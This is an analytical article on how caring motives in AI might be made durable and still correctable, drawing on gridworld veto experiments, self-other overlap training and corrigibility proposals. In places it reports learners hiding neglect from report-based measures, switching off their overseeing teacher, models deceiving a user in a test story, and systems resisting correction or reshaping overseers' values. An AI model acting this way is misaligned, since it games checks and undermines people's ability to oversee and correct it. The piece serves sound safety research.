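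## How could care be built to last, and at what cost?

In a small enough artificial world, a researcher can check how a machine would treat people in every situation it might meet, which isn't possible with a language model. Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University in Budapest built such a world to study Hinton's proposal. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), he argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. One neural network teaches another to put people's needs ahead of its own task. Balogh then removes the teacher and tests whether the learner still helps.

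### A world of thirsty people

A few people live in this world, and at any step one of them may ask for water. The learner then has two steps to bring it, and earns 3 points for giving clean water to the right person. It also has a task of its own, which Balogh compares to a video game that a child would rather keep playing. He can set the reward for this task as high as he likes. A faster version earns one point more but uses up the time left for helping. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the learner has to replace it before giving anyone a drink.

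The learner inherits a definition of harm that it can't change. The definition grades each event by what happens to the person: 1 if nobody comes to harm, 0.2 if a request goes unanswered, and 0 if someone gets poisoned water. From this, the learner develops a measure of acceptability, which scores each possible action by the best grade the learner can still guarantee after taking it. A veto then removes all actions that score below 0.5, and the learner picks the remaining action that gives it the most reward. If every action scores below 0.5, it may take only those with the highest score.

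Suppose the water is poisoned and the learner has two steps left:

| Action | Grade for this step alone | Score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 | No |
| Do the fast task | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Do the ordinary task | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the ordinary task, the learner has a single step, in which it can only hand over poisoned water or let the person go thirsty. The task looks harmless because nobody suffers during that step.

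### Why penalties and discounts fail

A simpler design would charge the learner a penalty, c, for causing harm. If its own task pays r, neglecting someone is worth r − c and helping is worth 3, so neglect pays once

r > 3 + c

With a penalty of 10, the learner neglects people when the reward for its task is more than 13. With a penalty of 1,000, it neglects them when the reward is more than 1,003. A penalty of more than 2M can work if the learner's own values always stay between −M and M. But a system that keeps finding more valuable projects may have no such limit.

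Developers could instead multiply the value of a harmful action by some fraction. Suppose ordinary work earns 1 point a step, and a harmful action comes with a one-time bonus. If the discount halves the action's value, the learner takes the harmful action once the bonus exceeds 36 points. If the action keeps only a hundredth of its value, the bonus has to exceed 3,391 points. A steeper discount raises the bonus needed, but a large enough bonus will always lead the learner to take the harmful action.

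A rise in the ordinary reward is less dangerous, because a learner that helps someone can return to its task afterwards and collect the higher reward too. The rise outweighs the discount only if the harmful action keeps more than about 93.6% of its value.

No reward, however large, can lead the learner to override a veto, because the veto removes harmful actions before the learner compares rewards. Similarly, a nurse who would never abandon a patient for money doesn't need to know how much is on offer. Balogh proves that if the learner's values can be of any size and the design doesn't change the values of permitted actions, only a complete veto is safe. Developers could instead rescale the values so that all permitted actions fall between 1 and 2 and all harmful ones between 0 and 1. This has the same effect, since the worst permitted action still ranks above the best harmful one.

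### Learning only from the recipient

A veto is only as reliable as the measure it uses. In Balogh's design, the measure is trained only on what happens to the people who may need water, and the learner's own reward can't alter it. The learner still needs some information about those people. When Balogh trained a learner on its own reward alone and then reversed every harm label, its behaviour stayed exactly the same, because the labels had never affected it.

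Suppose another source gets into the measure's training and always reports that everything is fine, which counts as a grade of 1. If this source supplies a share f of the training, the score for leaving someone thirsty settles at

(1 − f) × 0.2 + f × 1 = 0.2 + 0.8f

Neglect's score reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. Poisoning has a grade of 0, so its score equals f and reaches the threshold when f is 0.5. The learner can therefore tolerate a good deal of false reassurance, but as the reassurance increases, it accepts neglect before it accepts poisoning.

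Balogh ran this design five times, raising the reward for the learner's own task from 2 to 60 while it kept learning, and the learner caused no avoidable harm. When he made false reassurance a quarter of the measure's training, its decisions didn't change. At 40%, the measure began to permit neglect after 27 updates. But in the runs with at least this much contamination, wrong choices stayed below one in a thousand for at least another 129 steps, because the learner first had to discover that neglect now brought more reward. Watching only for people going thirsty would therefore have revealed the fault late.

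He also gave some learners a way to hide neglect. When the measure relied on reports, the learner hid neglect on almost every step and caused 22 times the unavoidable harm, while the reports showed no harm. The learner whose measure relied on the person's actual condition classed such hiding as neglect from the first example. A company that judges its care system by what old people report, or by what the system reports about them, is using a measure closer to the first.

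Contamination is harder to measure in a language model. Balogh cites experiments in which one model acquired another's traits by training on its output, even when that output was only sequences of numbers. This happened when the two models were of the same kind. A developer could therefore find nothing hostile to care in the training text and still weaken the model's care by training on it.

### What the tests covered

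In a harder test, Balogh let further learning change the network's internal representation, the pattern of activity from which it judges an action. He added a second world, in which the learner answers people and one particular word harms them. He then trained three networks on a new task, deliberately pushing their representations of harmful and harmless speech together.

Before accepting each change, the training procedure checked that the network could still make every required judgement with a margin to spare. If it couldn't, the procedure tried smaller changes, and if none worked, it left the network unchanged. For one network, the procedure accepted 48 of 120 proposed changes. All three networks still became much better at the new task. Without this safeguard, two networks ended up forbidding every action in some situations, and the third allowed harmful speech in 18 situations.

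Balogh then ran the protected networks from every situation in which someone needed help, in worlds of two, three and four people:

| World | Starting situations | Episodes with three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 72 | 216 |
| Speech | 90 | 270 |
| Both | 162 | 486 |

The networks completed all 270 speech episodes without using the harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in any of the 486 episodes. In 54 of the water episodes, some harm was unavoidable from the start, and the networks left someone thirsty rather than poison anyone. No episode lasted more than two actions. The 486 episodes are a complete check of two tiny worlds, but they can't show how the design would cope with a more varied one.

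An earlier version failed a test whose criteria Balogh had set in advance. One criterion was impossible to meet because it required less harm than the unavoidable minimum. But the test also exposed a real fault. In one of five runs, the learner kept working on its own task when the water was poisoned and it had two steps left, because its measure had learned from the immediate grades.

The later guarantee covers only the world that Balogh described to the network. The old scores let the learner work for a step before helping, because it would still have time to meet a single request. If two people ask for water at once, that delay leaves one of them thirsty. A real home would contain many distinctions that the designers left out.

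The guarantee also assumes that nobody, including the learner, can alter the veto or the rule for accepting changes. Balogh has no general result on whether the learner would choose to keep them. The veto makes care decisive in what the learner does, but it doesn't make the learner value care any more. A learner that valued only its own reward would have good reason to edit the veto if it could.

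One experiment suggests how this might go. During training, the teacher cuts off the learner's reward whenever it proposes something harmful. Balogh gave the learner a switch that disabled the teacher, and worked out when the learner would use it. It keeps the teacher only if

reward for helping ÷ reward for its own task ≥ γ³p ÷ (1 − γ + γp)

The learner discounts each further step by a factor γ of 0.95, and the chance p of a new request is 0.5, so the right-hand side is about 0.82. If helping earns 3 points, the learner switches its teacher off once its own task earns more than about 3.7. The definition of harm covers thirsty people but not the teacher, so the design doesn't protect the teacher from being switched off.

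### Other ways to build care

Other researchers have proposed very different ways to make care last, and each addresses a different failure:

| Route | Idea | Failure it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness as a training objective | Reward the system for what another person would find rewarding | A defeated function |
| Overlap between self and other | Make the system represent other people much as it represents itself | Removal, if it protects others as it protects itself |
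| Explained values | Give the system reasons it can agree with | Removal and reinterpretation |
| Control over when desires change | Fix some desires early, or let them go on learning | Drift if fixed, outdated desires if not |
| Restraint by other systems | Have caring systems stop uncaring ones | Any failure that affects only a few systems |

### Kindness and empathy

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) defines kindness as a motive to maximise another individual's reward, and proposes training a model directly on that motive. Suppose a widower writes that he is lonely. The model answers him, then writes the reply it expects from him. The training procedure swaps the names in the conversation and trains the model on the reward he would have received.

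Hewson's method assumes that the person in the conversation wants what the model wants, which Hewson admits is far from the truth. The method also considers only that person, so if he asks for help tormenting his neighbour, it ignores the neighbour's interests. Hewson reports no experiment, but argues that people's rewards already include a desire for autonomy, which should make the model respect it. But a powerful system could raise someone's reward by changing what he finds rewarding, so a sedated person might score very well.

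Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how human social drives could guide AI design, has a similar worry. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he expects an AI moved only by sympathy to maximise bliss, for instance by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He thinks people avoid this partly because they also want approval, and this desire develops into pride in being honest and respecting what others want.

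Byrnes is unsure whether pride would restrain a superintelligence. Pride's effect may depend on some chance of getting caught, and a superintelligence could arrange never to be caught. On the other hand, people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither will catch them.

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) draws on empathy research suggesting that brains represent other people's pain partly as they represent their own. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were the same except that one was about the model and the other about a man called Bob. They then trained the model to reduce the difference in its internal activity between the two.

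In the test story, Bob is a burglar who asks the model which room holds a valuable object that the model also wants to steal. The table shows how often the models misled him.

| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The training also carried over to a treasure-hunt story for the two larger models, which stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him almost every time. In a separate test, all three models could still nearly always distinguish what Bob believed from the information they had, so the training hadn't simply erased that distinction.

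These results concern honesty in very simple stories. A model that answers Bob as it would answer itself may be honest without caring what happens to him. Good care also depends on differences between self and other, since a hungry patient needs food and the system doesn't. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method as driven mainly by intuition, and notes that it relies on correctly identifying which internal activity represents the self and which represents others.

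*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a small network in which something like empathy arose during training. One circuit processed another agent's distress through the same channels as the network's own distress, and led the network to help. A different circuit produced tactical help. If larger systems are similar, we can't tell which circuit is responsible just by watching a system help people.

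Overlap between how a system represents itself and how it represents others might make care last if the system came to protect other people for the same reasons that it protects itself. But a system that can reflect will know that it isn't those other people. If training only made it behave as though it were, it might regard the overlap as a bias and correct it. It would keep the overlap only if it had also come to value what happens to other people.

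### Explaining values to the system

Anthropic tries to get its model Claude to agree with its values as well as act on them. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 consists mostly of explanations. Anthropic describes the honesty and care for people that it hopes for, gives its reasons, and says it hopes Claude will recognise these values as its own.

One worry is that a system might one day discover why its developers made it care. Telling it the reasons from the start leaves it less to discover. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that explanations may also help it in situations that its training didn't cover.

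But the training that presents the reasons also makes the system more likely to accept them. Anthropic concedes this in the constitution and doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the values are right. A system that can be persuaded by good reasons may also be persuaded by bad ones, for example by a user who spends hours arguing that some patient would be better off dead. The constitution therefore includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. As with Balogh's veto, no benefit is supposed to outweigh them. But Claude has to recognise when a prohibition applies, whereas Balogh's veto removes the action automatically.

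### Should an AI's desires stop changing?

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers a future AI that learns somewhat like a brain. Some of its learning changes what it believes, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, and some changes what it wants, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The AI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but developers could stop or limit changes to its desires.

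If an AI's desires keep changing, they match its reward more and more closely, including any mistakes in the reward. Suppose the reward depends partly on people's praise. The AI might at first try to help people and later learn to want the praise itself, which it could get by threatening their families. Stopping the changes early enough might preserve its wish to help.

Byrnes suggested something like this in 2023, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*. Developers would find the concept of human flourishing inside the AI, turn it into a very strong desire and limit later changes. He has since become more pessimistic. When people ask whether some strange new way of life counts as flourishing, they consult their own sense of what is good. An AI without human social instincts would have only associations with the word, and these might conflict in a situation nobody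 had faced before.

An AI could also protect its desires by avoiding experiences that would change them, just as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. A caring system might refuse a job that rewarded neglecting people. But a system with bad desires could likewise avoid the training that would correct them.

Byrnes at first thought that human compassion depended partly on a pause in learning. People learn compassion in one another's presence, and they don't unlearn it when they could harm someone far away without consequences. In his 2026 notes, he says he overstated this. A pause in learning can also preserve a phobia, and people are kind because their reward depends on whether they believe others are happy.

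After going back and forth, he now leans towards letting the AI's desires keep changing, as people's do, and trusting it to protect the values that matter to it. This relies on goal preservation, which does not protect against drift.

### Would caring systems restrain uncaring ones?

Hinton's plan is for AI mothers to control any that go rogue, so no single system has to be perfect. A second system could also detect drift that the first might miss because its own judgement had drifted along with its care.

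Copies of one system may all fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 systems, each with a 2% chance of losing its care. If they fail independently, about 20 will stop caring, and the rest can probably restrain them. If they are copies, there may instead be a 2% chance that they all stop caring and a 98% chance that none do. The average number of failures is the same, but if the copies fail, no caring systems are left to restrain them. Systems from different companies would be safer in this respect, though less so if they had all learned from the same texts or from one another's output.

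The caring systems would also be at a disadvantage in a conflict, because an uncaring system could threaten a hospital while its opponents would have to keep the patients safe. Byrnes argues that stopping a rogue AI would require systems that can devise and carry out unusual plans on their own, because the rogue wouldn't wait for human approval. People would then have to give these systems a lot of freedom. If the systems shared a mistaken idea of care, they might treat anyone who tried to correct one of them as a threat to be restrained.

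### The cost of care that nobody can change

All these routes become more dangerous if the developers made a mistake. Balogh notes that his strictest safeguard preserves "a wrong table as faithfully as a right one". If a care system's definition of harm left out loneliness, the system might keep its patients fed and safe but never let anyone visit them, and a perfect safeguard would preserve that behavior.

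The main argument for locking care in is that people who can correct a drive can also ruin it. A company in financial trouble might tell its system to spend less time on patients who pay little. A government might retrain it to report on the people it looks after. A patient who depends on the system would have good reason to want its care protected from future owners. Locking it in would also protect it from honest mistakes during updates, which can add up over many years.

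The opposing case is that nobody can yet reliably tell good care from something that resembles it. Even a drive that seemed right to everyone involved could look terrible later. In 1800, many people believed that a husband should control his wife's property, and a system built then to keep their idea of caring for women permanently would still be enforcing that control today.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could let people build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for an extremely long time, and stabilise many features of society for millions or even trillions of years. If so, a mistake could persist after the people who might have corrected it are gone.

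The better choice depends on how confident the developers can be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they built the care correctly. If they lock it in, the chance of good care is also 80%. If they leave it open to correction, people might repair a faulty drive 70% of the time but spoil a good one 10% of the time. The chance of good care is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

so correction is the better choice. If the developers are 95% sure, correction gives only 0.89, and locking the care in is better. With these figures, the balance tips at 87.5%.

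The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why the order matters. Developers can lock in a correctable drive later, when they have better evidence, but once they lock it in they can't reverse the decision. Current tests give them little reason to be 87.5% sure of a very capable system's motives. Keeping care correctable is therefore probably better for now, if the people who can change it are reasonably trustworthy.

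### Combining lasting care with correction

An agent that cares about someone may accept correction because it cares. A mother who is unknowingly giving her son the wrong dose of medicine would want the doctor to tell her. But a superintelligent system might soon stop believing that people could know better than it does, and it would then resist correction for the sake of those it cares about.

Anthropic's constitution tries to deal with this by asking Claude, during the current period of AI development, to give not undermining appropriate human oversight priority over its broader ethical judgement. Claude may object openly or decline to take part, but it shouldn't deceive its overseers or sabotage their work. Anthropic asks for this because training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. It also says it doesn't want the commitment to depend on whether Claude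 accepts this argument. That is sensible, since a model with bad values may well reject the argument, but it also means Anthropic can't rely entirely on explanation to make the commitment last.

A more mathematical approach changes the system's goal so that it gains nothing by preventing correction. Suppose a system expects an outcome worth 10 by its current values if it stays as it is, and 7 if people correct it. Adding 3 to the value of being corrected would remove its reason to resist. The corrigibility transformation, a recent proposal described in a comment on Byrnes's post *Reward Function Design*, has a similar aim and is meant to keep an AI useful while allowing people to shut it down.

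According to the comment, the proposal assumes that the AI tries to maximise its reward and uses causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice would cause. The assumption about reward fits badly with engineered care. A system that helps an old man only for the reward may be easier to correct than one that loves him, but it is also more likely to abandon him when the reward changes.

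In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose combining inner motives with outside control. They trace morality to mammals' care for their offspring, which gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups, and they would give AI a sense of self and empathy as a basis for similar motives. People would still make the final decisions, helped by automated checks for faulty values. The motives and controls are meant to compensate for each other's failures. But Zeng and colleagues warn that a system that understands other minds well could use that understanding to deceive its overseers. They also expect human values to change along with the AI's. This adds a further risk, because a persuasive system might change its overseers' idea of good care until they no longer saw anything to correct.

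Developers might also hold only part of the drive fixed. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes metagoals, which are goals about a system's other goals and would either keep those goals stable or allow them to change in moderation. A care system could have a metagoal of keeping its concern for people while letting its idea of good care improve slowly.

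One of Balogh's experiments gives this idea some support. He gave a teacher a faulty rule that was too cautious about one action and too permissive about another, and compared three learners. A learner with a frozen measure kept both faults. One whose measure also learned from its own reward corrected the excessive caution, but in four runs out of five it exploited the excessive permissiveness. Only the learner whose measure depended entirely on what happened to the recipient repaired both faults, so keeping the source of learning fixed worked better than freezing what the system had already learned.

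That learner could correct its teacher's rule but not the definition of harm it had inherited. If the definition left out loneliness, the learner couldn't add it from experience, so people would still need a way to change the definition. They could make this process slow, for instance by requiring the developers, an independent regulator and representatives of the patients to agree, and then a public delay before the change took effect. A bankrupt company's new owner then couldn't remove the system's care overnight. But if the system turned out to be doing serious harm, its patients would have to live with it until the delay ended, unless someone could switch the system off sooner.
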